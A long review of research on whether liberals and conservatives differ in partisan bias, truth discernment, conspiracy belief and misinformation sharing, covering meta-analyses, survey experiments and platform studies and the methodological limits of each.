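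Liberals and conservatives were both clearly biased, and to very similar degrees. The average was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of congenial information would be higher than one of uncongenial information about 63% of the time among liberals and 65% among conservatives, compared with 50% if there were no bias. When the team instead averaged the differences between the two sides within each experiment, the result was 0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.020 to 0.038).

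An earlier version of the analysis, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2017), covered 41 experiments and found an average bias of 0.248 for liberals and 0.247 for conservatives. It also reported that the relative bias of the two sides differed by topic, but these differences were not statistically significant in the published version. The table shows the six topics with at least three experiments.

| Topic | Experiments | Liberal bias (r) | Conservative bias (r) |
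|---|---|---|---|
| Capital punishment | 6 | 0.196 | 0.300 |
| Presidential behaviour | 5 | 0.298 | 0.254 |
| Welfare | 4 | 0.298 | 0.316 |
| Environment | 4 | 0.310 | 0.362 |
| Abortion | 3 | 0.226 | 0.137 |
| Gun control | 3 | 0.225 | 0.238 |

With so few experiments per topic, real differences could easily go undetected. Individual experiments varied much more. In a health care experiment with 1,633 participants, the bias was 0.449 for conservatives and 0.106 for liberals. In a gun control experiment with 156 participants, it was 0.270 for liberals and −0.248 for conservatives, who rated the evidence favouring the liberal position more highly.

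Some of this is chance, but Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true difference in bias between liberals and conservatives also varies between experiments, mostly by no more than 0.175 in either direction. So the near-zero average does not mean that the two sides are equally biased on every issue.

Unpublished experiments found less bias than published ones (0.139 versus 0.266), so the published literature may exaggerate how biased people are in general. The gap in bias between liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly between published and unpublished experiments.

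### Objections to the comparison

*False Equivalence* (Baron and Jost, 2019) disputes this conclusion. It argues that researchers chose their issues and materials for purposes other than comparing left and right, and did so in ways that systematically avoided differences between the sides. A researcher who only wants to demonstrate partisan bias will probably pick an issue on which both sides have strong, opposite views, such as the death penalty. An average over such issues may not represent political disagreement as a whole.

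In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto and the same co-authors (2019) replied that researchers' lack of interest in comparing the two sides is an advantage, because those with no favoured answer have less reason to steer the result. Only 11 of the 48 eligible articles had reported enough to calculate separate figures for liberals and conservatives. They also pointed out that equally strong preferences need not produce equal bias. For example, Democrats could judge a policy on its details while Republicans relied on the party label, and the experiments would have detected that difference.

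This is a good answer to the charge that the choice of topics guaranteed symmetry. It does not show that the topics were representative, and Ditto's team doubts that anyone could define the population of political opinions well enough to sample from it. The finding is therefore best read as applying to well-known American controversies, and the 51 experiments cover a fairly wide range of them.

Baron and Jost also argue that psychologists tend to treat left and right as equally at fault when they are not. They question the common claim that the field has a liberal bias, and cite other research as evidence that "epistemic virtues", habits of mind that help people reach true beliefs, are more common among liberals.

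In reply, Ditto's team cites evidence that liberal bias is a real risk. In a 1975 study, liberal psychologists rated a manuscript more highly when its results favoured a left-wing group. In a 2012 survey, most social psychologists said they would discriminate against conservatives at least somewhat in decisions such as hiring and reviewing. However, the team accepts that some researchers may prefer to find equivalence, and that this would be just as harmful. It also stresses that similar psychology does not make two ideologies morally equal.

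Both suspicions about researchers are plausible, but they point in opposite directions, so neither gives much reason to adjust the figures.

### Bias or rational updating

The most damaging objection, if it succeeds, is that the experiments do not measure irrational bias. Baron and Jost consider it rational to evaluate new information in light of prior beliefs. For example, a physicist has good reason to doubt a report of a perpetual motion machine.

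Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, makes the point precisely:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose Ruth thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, while Omar thinks there is a 20% chance. Both read that a study found a deterrent effect. They cannot tell whether its methods were sound, so each starts by assuming a 50% chance that they were. A sound study is right 90% of the time, and a flawed one is right 50% of the time.

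Before reading the result, Ruth expects a sound study to find deterrence with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For Omar the figure is 0.26. Both expect a flawed study to find it half the time. Once they know the result, their estimates that the study is sound become:

$$\text{Ruth: } \frac{0.74}{0.74 + 0.50} \approx 60\% \qquad \text{Omar: } \frac{0.26}{0.26 + 0.50} \approx 34\%$$

If the study had found no deterrence, the two percentages would swap. Ruth and Omar would therefore show "partisan bias" in a matched-information experiment, although neither wants a particular answer and both have reasoned correctly.

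Ruth and Omar also give the study the same weight when they revise their views on deterrence. The study had a 70% chance of finding deterrence if the effect is real and a 30% chance if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 7 to 3 for both of them. Ruth's confidence that the effect is real rises from 80% to about 90%, and Omar's rises from 20% to about 37%.

Omar would be biased if he then used his low opinion of the study to discount it again, because he would be counting his prior belief twice. If he used 34% instead of 50% for the study's soundness in the calculation, the likelihood ratio would fall to about 1.75, and he would end up at 30% instead of 37%.

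Ditto's team focuses on this kind of mistake in its reply. The team argues that Bayes' theorem allows prior beliefs to affect a person's final view but does not determine the likelihood ratio, which should depend on independent signs of quality, such as a study's methods. Someone who judged evidence only by its fit with existing beliefs would dismiss even excellent evidence against them. The meta-analysis therefore excluded experiments that measured only general attitudes, such as support for the death penalty after reading a study, and kept those that measured ratings of the evidence itself.

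The exclusion helps, but Ruth and Omar rated the evidence itself differently, and neither made an error. Prior beliefs can legitimately affect a quality rating whenever readers can't fully assess the methods, which must be common among people who aren't researchers. If readers knew for certain that the methods were sound, they would learn nothing more about quality from the result, and a difference in their ratings would be harder to excuse.

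Some of the experiments are much harder to explain this way. In one, people were more willing to accept an ambiguous ballot mark as a valid vote if it was for their own candidate. In another, people judged the same dirty campaign trick more harshly when the other party used it. It may be reasonable to expect opponents to cheat more often, but that is no reason to think an identical trick is worse when they use it.

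Ditto's team also described four typical results to 401 Americans, and over 90% of those asked about each one called it bias. This shows that the experiments capture what people usually mean by the word, though a judgement can be rational even if most people call it biased.

The objection applies most strongly to experiments that attach a party's name to an unfamiliar policy, where the team accepts that following a trusted party can be a sensible shortcut. Changing the source produced an average bias of 0.251, and changing the content 0.236, so policy endorsements alone do not explain the overall result.

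Equal scores in the experiments show that people on the left and right respond to the political direction of evidence to a similar degree, but not that their responses are equally unreasonable. If one side's prior beliefs had better support, its scepticism towards opposing evidence would be more justified. Baron and Jost argue that it is incoherent to discuss bias without standards for accuracy and consistency.

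### Separating wishes from prior beliefs

Kahan (2016) distinguishes confirmation bias, in which people weigh new evidence by how well it fits their existing beliefs, from politically motivated reasoning, in which they weigh it by how well it suits their political identity. The two are hard to tell apart because political identity has often shaped the existing beliefs, so evidence that suits one usually fits the other.

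Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment to separate motivated reasoning from the effect of prior beliefs. People first estimate a quantity, such as a crime figure, so that they think the true value is equally likely to be above or below their estimate. A source then tells them that the estimate is too high or too low. They should expect a source that always tells the truth to say "too high" with 50% probability, and the same of a source that always lies, so the message gives a Bayesian no evidence about whether to trust the source. If people trust it more when the message suits their politics, prior beliefs cannot explain the difference. Thaler found evidence of such motivated reasoning on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws.

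*Of preferences and priors* reports four studies, with 4,010 participants in total, that used blinding instead. Some participants rated a piece of politically relevant research before learning its result, and others rated it afterwards. The blinded ratings served as an impartial benchmark. Knowing the result changed people's ratings. Prior beliefs accounted for some of this effect, as Baron and Jost argued, but preferences also contributed independently.

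Another approach is to create new loyalties. In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) randomly assigned people identities, so the groups did not differ in prior knowledge about them. In one of the two experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, a fake personality test assigned participants to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece".

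Across the two experiments, which had 1,411 participants, people accepted statements that flattered their new team more readily than statements that favoured the other team. Even a trivial loyalty can evidently bias judgements of fact. But participants had not spent years getting news from their own team's channels, so the experiments cannot show how much of the disagreement between Democrats and Republicans comes from loyalty and how much from different information.

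For climate change, the answer remains unclear. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, a review of research on why Americans disagree about the issue, argues that the findings fit two explanations equally well. People may reject evidence because it conflicts with their existing beliefs, or they may want accurate beliefs but differ in which evidence they find credible. A Republican could make the same error by refusing to listen to the right experts or by trusting the wrong ones.

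### Two national experiments on asymmetry

These newer designs mainly test whether motivated reasoning exists, and are less informative about which side does more of it. In *Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Guay and Johnston (2021) compared the two sides directly in two national survey experiments. They also tested the usual reason for expecting more bias on the right, that a need for certainty makes people resist unwelcome information.

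The experiments covered abortion, gun control, immigration and the minimum wage. In one, respondents read a study's numerical results and had to interpret them. The correct answer in one example depended on recognizing that 107 out of 128 (84%) is a larger share than 223 out of 298 (75%), although 223 is the larger number. Because the task had a right answer, the researchers did not have to rely on opinions about quality. People were more likely to answer correctly when the correct conclusion suited their politics.

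In the other experiment, respondents rated a study's evidence, including whether its sample was large enough and whether it supported a causal claim. They gave ratings roughly 0.2 to 0.4 of a standard deviation higher when the results suited their politics.

Guay and Johnston found little evidence that politically motivated reasoning was stronger on either side. Conservatives did report a greater need for certainty, as earlier research had found, but people with a greater need for certainty were not more prone to this bias. The personality difference therefore does not seem to be a major source of the bias, which helps explain how decades of research on conservative personality can be compatible with the symmetrical results of Ditto and colleagues.

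Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues (2023), in *A Replication of Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, reanalysed the data to check whether the result could be misleading. If one side were worse at arithmetic, calculation errors could hide a difference in political bias, but Democrats got 43% of a separate set of seven maths questions right and Republicans 44%. The main results also held when Briggs and colleagues changed the statistical controls or kept only people whose party and ideology matched. These checks make a mistake in the analysis unlikely, but they used the original respondents, so they do not show whether a new sample would give the same result.

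### Equal bias and unequal error

Ditto's team distinguishes bias (how people reach a belief) from accuracy (whether the belief is true). They note that two groups could process information the same way but differ in accuracy because one group's media are less reliable.

If everyone judged false claims as the invented voter Dana does, and 70 out of 100 falsehoods in circulation favoured conservatives, a typical conservative who saw them all would believe 24 and a typical liberal 16, even though they were equally biased. Kelly Garrett gave this kind of explanation for why conservatives in the United States are mistaken more often.

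Bias can also lead to true beliefs. Someone who accepts the scientific consensus on climate change only because their party does is right for a poor reason, and would have accepted a false claim just as readily if the party had endorsed it.

The experiments therefore weaken the claim that conservatives are generally worse at handling political evidence, which would be one reason to expect right-leaning statements to be less accurate across the board. They don't show whether conservatives hold more false beliefs on particular subjects because they encounter more falsehoods about those subjects. Testing this requires checking people's beliefs against the facts, preferably using claims that weren't selected for their politics, such as those in randomly sampled news.

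## Truth discernment: whether one side believes more falsehoods

To measure truth discernment, researchers show people a mix of true and false news items and ask how accurate each one is. A person's score is their mean rating of the true items minus their mean rating of the false ones. The table shows made-up ratings for three readers, on a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 6 (completely accurate).

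| Reader | True item A | True item B | False item C | False item D | Mean, true | Mean, false | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Chloe | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Ben and Chloe have the same score for opposite reasons. Ben believes nearly everything, while Chloe rejects the falsehoods as firmly as Ana does but also doubts the true items. Many researchers therefore also report response bias, a person's general tendency to call items true or false.

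The score also depends on which items the researchers choose. Suppose they replace item D with a rumour that Ben happens to know is false, and he rates it 0. His mean for false items drops to 2.5 and his discernment rises to 3, the same as Ana's, although Ben has not changed.

Most people can tell true news from false to some extent. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries, who on average rated true news 1.12 standard deviations higher for accuracy than false news. They were better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. People were more sceptical of news that didn't suit their politics, but they were about as good at telling true from false as they were with news that did.

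### News items sampled at random

Clemm von Hohenberg tried to avoid hand-picked items by sampling from nearly the whole supply of American political news. One source was 775,282 articles that appeared on Google News between October 2019 and May 2020. Google favours authoritative outlets, so these articles were unlikely to include much false news. The study therefore also drew on 710 items that the fact-checkers Snopes, PolitiFact and Truth or Fiction had rated completely true or completely false over the same period.

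The final sample had 40 randomly chosen items from each source, excluding opinion pieces and non-political stories. All 40 Google News items were true, as were nine of the fact-checked items, making 49 true items and 31 false ones. A politically balanced group of 385 raters judged which side each item suited. Then 1,393 Americans each read eight of the 80 items and rated their accuracy from 0 to 6.

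Conservatives distinguished true items from false ones less well than liberals did. The model predicts that people who called themselves extremely liberal would rate true items 1.13 points higher than false ones, compared with 0.6 points for people who called themselves extremely conservative. Between people one step left and one step right of the middle of the seven-point ideology scale, the predicted gap differs by only about 0.18 points.

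Conservatives in the sample also trusted the media less and had slightly lower digital literacy, but neither difference explained the gap. Cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first intuition, could not explain it either, because it was unrelated to ideology.

Partisan bias, by contrast, was greater on the left. The most liberal respondents rated congenial items about half a point higher than uncongenial ones, while the most conservative showed no reliable difference. Ditto's team combined 51 experiments and found nearly equal bias on the two sides, but those experiments used matched versions of the same information, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

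In Clemm von Hohenberg's sample, the false items were on average 0.52 points more conservative than the true ones, on a scale from −2 (liberal) to 2 (conservative). A perfectly accurate reader would therefore believe more of the liberal-leaning items. The measure would count this as bias in a liberal reader and as the reverse of bias in a conservative one, so some of the liberals' apparent bias may have been accuracy.

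Clemm von Hohenberg also drew subsets of the data in which the true and false items were more politically balanced. As the balance improved, both differences between liberals and conservatives tended to disappear. This suggests that much of the gap in discernment came from the mix of news items rather than from the readers, although a real difference is also harder to detect in smaller subsets.

People do not read a random sample of the news. To simulate a more partisan diet, Clemm von Hohenberg kept each side's ratings of the 40 items that leaned its way and ten random items that leaned the other way. Over 200 simulations, average discernment fell from 1.13 to 1.05 for the most liberal respondents and from 0.6 to 0.58 for the most conservative. Discernment fell more for liberals because a larger share of the falsehoods they saw now suited their politics, while most of the falsehoods conservatives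 saw had already suited theirs before the change.

The liberals' diet contained an average of 13.75 false items, compared with 25 in the conservatives'. Liberals would therefore pick up fewer false beliefs in total, even though the partisan diet reduced their discernment more.

All the false items came from fact-checkers' archives, so the conservative lean of those items could partly reflect which stories fact-checkers chose to examine. A sample from eight months of news may also not represent other periods well.

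### The trouble with a small set of headlines

Most studies use far fewer items, which the researchers choose themselves. In an influential 2019 study, Pennycook and Rand showed people 12 true and 12 false headlines, half of them favourable to Democrats and half to Republicans. Hillary Clinton's supporters were better at telling true headlines from false ones than Donald Trump's supporters.

Clemm von Hohenberg tested how much this result depended on the particular headlines by repeating the comparison with subsets of them. Each subset had 16 of the 24 headlines, four of the six in each category (true and pro-Democrat, for example). Democrats were significantly more discerning in only 49.2% of 500 subsets drawn at random from the 50,625 possible. With the other subsets, the original researchers would have reported no difference or even an advantage for Republicans.

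Recruiting more participants does not solve this problem. Some false headlines fool many more Republicans than Democrats, while others fool many more Democrats. If this partisan gap has a standard deviation of 0.6 points across all false headlines, estimating its average from 12 headlines gives a standard error of at least 0.17 points, however many people rate them. With 100 headlines, the standard error could be as low as 0.06 points.

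The reanalysis may slightly exaggerate the problem, because a score based on 16 ratings is noisier than one based on 24. The original finding also held on average across the draws. But it rests on only 24 headlines, and a study using a different 24 could reach a different conclusion without either team making a mistake. That may be one reason earlier studies disagree about whether conservatives are less discerning.

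### The most widely shared claims

Another way to limit the researchers' discretion is to use the stories that attract the most attention. Garrett and Bond did this for six months in 2019 in *Susceptibility of Conservatives to Political Misperceptions*. Every two weeks, they started with the 5,000 news stories that had the most reactions, shares and comments on Facebook and Twitter. They chose ten political stories with a clearly true claim and ten with a clearly false one, and summarised each claim in a short statement.

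A panel of 1,204 Americans rated the statements from "definitely true" to "definitely false", and 801 to 908 of them took part in each later wave. The 12 waves covered 240 statements in total. The researchers measured discernment as roughly the probability that a person rates a random true statement as more likely to be true than a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

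Conservatives did worse at telling true statements from false ones, and the estimated score for strong conservatives was closer to the score expected from guessing than to the score for strong liberals. Conservatives were also more likely to call any statement true. Ohio State News reports that 41% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats said "definitely true" to a false statement that Hillary Clinton had sold a fifth of the country's uranium to Russia in return for donations. It also reports that 54% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans said "definitely true" to a true statement that government investigators had found extreme overcrowding in Texas migrant facilities.

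Five Democrats and five Republicans from a separate group also judged which party each statement would help if it were true. These are the results, converted from percentages into numbers of statements.

| | Helps the left | Helps the right | Helps neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 78 (65%) | 12 (10%) | 30 (25%) |
| False statements | 28 (23%) | 55 (46%) | 37 (31%) |

Given this mixture, Democrats who believe whatever suits their party will look well informed, and Republicans who do the same will look badly informed. In Garrett and Bond's model, predicted discernment rises from 0.63 to 0.77 when the share of true statements that help a person's own party rises from 10% to 90%. The same increase among false statements lowers it from 0.71 to 0.60.

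The political slant of the claims explained part of the gap between liberals and conservatives, but conservatives still did worse after the researchers adjusted for it. How much worse is not entirely clear. Garrett and Bond call the slant a partial explanation in one place and most of the explanation in another, and Ohio State News reports that after the adjustment conservatives were only "slightly" more likely to hold false beliefs. The two sides did equally well when most of the true stories were politically neutral. When more of the true stories were political, liberals improved and conservatives did not.

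Poulsen, Bond and Garrett (2023), in *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, found that 48 of the 120 viral falsehoods came from satirical news and so weren't attempts to deceive. Many people who shared those stories presumably got the joke. Fewer people believed the satirical claims than the other falsehoods, but some did. Democrats believed fewer of the falsehoods than Republicans did, even after the researchers took into account which party each claim helped.

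The table also shows how often the claims that helped each side were true, which is closer to what matters for a truthfulness reward. Of the claims that helped the left, 74% were true (78 out of 106), compared with 18% of those that helped the right (12 out of 67).

This contrast looks larger than it is because Garrett and Bond deliberately collected equal numbers of true and false stories. If 95% of viral political stories were true, and the mix of slants among true stories and among false ones stayed the same, about 98% of the claims that helped the left would be true, compared with about 81% of those that helped the right. The difference would still be real, but a rule that treated right-leaning claims as false would be wrong about four times out of five. A claim can also help a party without expressing its outlook. The report on overcrowding, for example, helped Democrats but did not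 recommend any policy.

Garrett and Bond suspect that falsehoods favoured the right partly because foreign governments were trying to stir up conflict and partly because President Trump promoted falsehoods that suited him. They leave open how much the pattern depends on which party holds power.

### Thirty-one experiments combined

Combining many studies makes the result less dependent on any one set of headlines. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments. Participants judged about 68% of the headlines correctly.

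Republicans were worse than Democrats at telling true headlines from false ones. After adjusting for age, education and analytical thinking, the gap was 0.42 on a scale where the average person scored 1.19 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.51). Republicans were also slightly more inclined to call a headline true.

Members of both parties were more likely to believe headlines that favored their side, and the strength of this tendency did not differ credibly between them. The experiments on partisan bias also found similar bias on both sides.

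This is the strongest evidence that the gap is not a fluke of one study's headlines. However, combining studies only cancels out errors from choices that vary between them. Researchers in this field take false headlines mainly from fact-checkers and true ones mainly from mainstream outlets, and almost all of the experiments used equal numbers of each. If these shared choices favour one party, combining more studies will not remove the error.

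There is much less evidence from outside the United States. *Conservatives are less accurate than liberals at recognizing false climate statements* (2024) reanalysed the answers of 1,721 people in 12 countries. Conservatives were worse at spotting the false statements, and exposure to climate disinformation made them less discerning. So the asymmetry is not purely American, at least on this subject. But the best-known falsehoods about climate change suit the right, so the result may not extend to other subjects.

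### Conspiracy theories

Surveys of conspiracy theories cover a wider range of beliefs, and their results depend heavily on which theories researchers ask about. In *Are Republicans and Conservatives More Likely to Believe Conspiracy Theories?*, Enders, Farhart and colleagues examined 52 theories in American surveys from 2016 to 2021. Republicans were more likely to believe that global warming is a hoax or that Barack Obama's birth certificate was fake. Democrats were more likely to believe that Trump was a Russian asset or that the Koch brothers, wealthy conservative donors, controlled the world.

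Many other theories appealed equally to both sides, including ones about fluoride and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. So did a theory researchers invented, that the government was imposing compact fluorescent light bulbs because their light makes people easier to control. A researcher could make conspiracy belief look mainly right-wing, mainly left-wing or evenly spread by choosing different theories from this list.

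The pattern also varies between countries. Enders and colleagues asked about 11 theories in 20 other countries and found an average correlation of 0.03 between right-wing views and belief in them. Even the idea that global warming is a hoax was more popular on the left in Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

Since nobody can say what a representative set of conspiracy theories would be, the team also tested five accusations that could be made against either party, such as that its leaders were secretly plotting with large banks to lie about the economy. Half of the participants read versions that accused Democrats, and the other half read versions that accused Republicans. The team did this in two surveys, which gave ten comparisons. In five of them, Democrats and Republicans were about equally inclined to believe accusations against the other party. In the other five, Democrats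 were more inclined to do so.

A third approach is to measure how conspiratorially people think in general, by asking whether they agree, for example, that a few people will always run things even in a democracy. Across 18 American surveys from 2012 to 2021, conspiracy thinking was almost unrelated to ideology, with an average correlation of 0.04. The year 2016 was a temporary exception. On a five-point scale, the Republican average rose from 3.13 in 2012 to 3.52 in October 2016, when Trump was campaigning on conspiracy theories. Two years later it was back at 3.17, and the Democratic average barely changed over the same period.

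*On modeling the correlates of conspiracy thinking* also found that party and ideology did not predict general conspiracy thinking once the analysis adjusted for other psychological traits. That test may be too strict, because adjusting for those traits could hide a real difference between the sides if conservatives and liberals differ on them.

Other research does find more conspiracy thinking on parts of the right. *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not* (Samore, Fessler and colleagues, 2018) used the 2016 election to test whether conservatives had seemed more suspicious only because they were out of power. Conservatism still predicted a conspiratorial outlook after Republicans won. *Conspiracy Mentality*, a study of 26 countries, found this outlook most common among supporters of parties seen as extreme right.

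*The MAGA movement and political violence in 2024* reports a national survey in which 40.2% of Republicans who belong to Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement strongly agreed that some organisation deliberately and secretly spreads certain diseases. Among people who were neither Republicans nor part of the movement, 9.6% did. This comparison leaves out all other Republicans, so it does not show a difference between right and left as a whole. Conspiracy thinking may be common in one wing of the party and rare in the rest, which an average over all conservatives would hide. It may also have increased among Republicans since 2021, when the surveys that Enders and colleagues used ended.

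### Different people or different news

In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) accept that many studies find American conservatives more likely to believe misinformation. They conclude that it is unclear whether conservatives are more vulnerable to it or are targeted with more of it.

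Evidence from the pandemic suggests that the news supply helps explain why one side believes more falsehoods. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* found that, in the American sample, trust in conservative news outlets was a fairly strong predictor of false beliefs about the virus. Once the analysis included trust in conservative and liberal outlets, being conservative no longer predicted false beliefs. But some people may have chosen which outlets to trust because they already held those beliefs.

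A gap still remained when Garrett and Bond adjusted for the slant of the claims, and when Sultan and colleagues took into account how well each headline suited the reader. This remaining gap may not be psychological, because the adjustments deal only with the items in the study and not with what people had read beforehand. Sultan and colleagues found that people were much more likely to call a headline true if it seemed familiar, although only six of the experiments measured this. If more falsehoods circulate among Republicans, more of the false headlines in an experiment will be familiar to them, and they will do worse even on a balanced set.

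Supply and psychology also affect each other. Clemm von Hohenberg mentions teenagers in Macedonia who wrote false stories for money during the 2016 election and settled on stories for Trump supporters because those did better than stories for Bernie Sanders supporters. If conservative readers were more receptive, their psychology would have helped create the lopsided supply. Garrett and Bond likewise can't rule out that conservative media produce misleading stories because their audience wants them.

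Some of the gap may come from how much people care about being right when they answer. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* reports experiments in which motivating people to be accurate closed a substantial part of the gap between liberals and conservatives. It made people better at recognising true headlines but not false ones. Since motivation gives people no new information, some participants must have been able to judge these headlines better than their usual answers suggested.

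A truthfulness reward scores statements rather than people, so the claims in circulation matter more than the psychology of those who believe them. Evidence from Clemm von Hohenberg and from Garrett and Bond suggests that right-leaning claims in circulation are more often false, but it dates from 2019 and 2020, and the false claims in it had either gone viral or attracted a fact-checker's attention.

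## Misinformation sharing: what the platform data show

Survey experiments test people on headlines that researchers picked. Social media records show what people chose to post, so they are closer to the supply of claims. Much of this evidence comes from Twitter (now X), which used to let researchers collect its data in bulk.

### Suspensions after the 2020 election

American conservatives have long complained that social media companies punish them for their politics. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined another explanation, that conservatives shared more of the material the companies were trying to stop. The researchers identified 100,000 Twitter users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020, then randomly sampled 4,500 who had posted #Trump2020 and 4,500 who had posted #VoteBidenHarris2020.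 By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group (Mosleh, 2024, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*).

The researchers looked at the links these users had posted before the election. They chose 60 news sites, 20 each from the mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news categories, and had eight professional fact-checkers rate how trustworthy each site was. Conservatives might reject those ratings, so the team also collected ratings from 970 laypeople, balanced between Republicans and Democrats. By the balanced panel's ratings, the median Trump-hashtag user shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden-hashtag user. The Trump group also shared far more low-quality links by the Republican panellists' ratings alone.

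The lay panel does not seem to have distrusted outlets merely for leaning right. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* lists the New York Post and the Daily Mail, along with The New York Times, among the sites the panel trusted relatively well, and sites such as Before It's News among those it trusted least. Laypeople may distrust names they don't recognise, but the fact-checkers' ratings also produced a gap of about four to one.

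Comparing medians also addresses the common worry that a few hyperactive accounts produce most of the misinformation, because an account that posts thousands of links can greatly raise its group's average but hardly moves the median. The sample is still unusual, since most Americans never post a campaign hashtag. The Trump-hashtag accounts also had a higher estimated likelihood of being bots, so some of the "conservative" sharing may not have come from people.

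Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm* quotes a simulation from the Nature paper in which every link to a low-quality site carries a 1% chance of suspension for the user who posts it. This politically neutral rule would suspend 2.41 times as many users from the Trump group as from the Biden group, so Twitter's unequal suspensions do not by themselves prove that it was biased.

The simulated ratio of 2.41 depends on the assumed chance of suspension per link, so the difference between it and the real ratio of 4.4 does not measure Twitter's bias. If each link carries a 1% chance, someone who posts 10 low-quality links has about a 10% chance of suspension and someone who posts 40 has about a 33% chance, a ratio of 3.5. For 100 and 400 links, the chances are 63% and 98%, and the ratio falls to 1.5. Twitter also suspended accounts for other reasons, including automation. The researchers accept that their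 analysis does not rule out some bias by the company.

Similar patterns appeared in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, dating from 2016 to 2023. In one of these, a survey experiment in 16 countries, conservatives shared more false claims about COVID-19 than liberals did. This extends the result to many countries, but only for claims about COVID-19.

David Rand, one of the researchers, cautioned that the users in the study do not represent Americans in general and that the findings cover a particular period. Reason adds that Trump's supporters had an obvious motive to share stories about a stolen election in 2020, and supposes that after 2016 Democrats shared more dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat. It offers no data for the second claim, and one of the seven datasets, on Facebook sharing in 2016, shows the opposite pattern for that year as a whole.

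### Politicians' links in the United States and abroad

Politicians are convenient to study because researchers know their identities and parties. For *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* (2022), Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues collected 3.4 million tweets that members of the US Congress and the British and German parliaments posted between January 2016 and March 2022. They looked up the linked sites in the database of NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites from 0 to 100 on credibility and transparency, and classified sites scoring below 60 as untrustworthy.

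| Country | Main conservative party | Main centre-left party |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.86% (Republicans) | 0.43% (Democrats) |
| United Kingdom | 0.25% (Conservatives) | 0.05% (Labour) |
| Germany | 0.18% (CDU/CSU) | 0.03% (SPD) |

The percentages are the shares of each party's rated links that led to untrustworthy sites. The conservative party's share is higher in all three countries, by a factor of about five to nine. But the British and German gaps are tiny in absolute terms, and the conservative parties there shared untrustworthy links about half as often as the American Democrats. Lasser and colleagues warn that the British and German figures are based on very few such links.

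The American gap also grew. Republicans' share of untrustworthy links rose from 2.4% in 2016–2018 to 5.5% in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share stayed at 0.4%. A second list of untrustworthy sites, compiled independently of NewsGuard, showed the same trend. No other party in the comparison changed in this way. Germany's far-right AfD had a higher share than the Republicans throughout, but its share fell from 8.3% to 6.4%. Parties on Germany's extreme left also shared more untrustworthy links than those in the centre.

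So the Republican figures might reflect something other than being right-wing. In *When Do Parties Lie?*, Törnberg and Chueri (2025) investigated this using 32 million tweets sent between 2017 and 2022 by 8,198 members of parliament in 26 countries. They gave each of 177 parties a factuality score based on the sites its politicians linked to. They compared these scores with the party's position on economic issues and with its populism, meaning how far it sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite.

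Among populist parties, those on the right linked to less factual sites than those on the left did, but being further right made no detectable difference among parties with no populist rhetoric. Radical-right parties had the lowest predicted factuality scores of any party family, significantly lower than all but conservative and single-issue parties. Törnberg and Chueri suggest that conservative and radical-right parties have become harder to tell apart in recent years.

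They conclude that right-wing politics as such has no link to misinformation, which goes a little further than their model allows. Because the model includes an interaction between populism and left–right position, its separate estimate for left–right position describes only parties with a populism score of zero. Right-wing parties taken together did have somewhat lower factuality scores, but the result shows that this average hides a large difference between, say, a conventional pro-business party and a nationalist party hostile to the press. A reward model that penalised everything typical of the right would treat the two alike.

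### Sites, claims and beliefs

Counting links to unreliable sites measures false claims only indirectly. It treats an accurate football score on a disreputable site as misinformation and leaves out a false story in a respected newspaper. To check their measure, Törnberg and Chueri had someone who didn't know the database's outlet ratings read 250 of the articles that politicians had shared. Most of the articles from low-factuality outlets were misleading or false, but some were not.

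Coverage is another problem. After removing links to social media and search engines, Lasser and colleagues found ratings for only 46.5% of the links from members of Congress. Links also appear in only a small fraction of posts, and none of these studies would detect a false claim that a politician typed directly into a tweet. If Democrats and Republicans differ in how often they make such claims, the overall gap in misinformation could be larger or smaller than the gap in links.

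Even a perfect count of shared falsehoods would not explain why people share them. Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022), in *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation*, found that conservatives on Twitter saw and shared more misinformation about COVID-19. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* used fact-checks of public figures to estimate how much misinformation users were exposed to through the accounts they followed. It reports that people who followed less accurate figures shared news from lower-quality outlets, even after adjusting for ideology. These people were more often conservative, but they chose whom to follow, so the association does not show that exposure caused their sharing.

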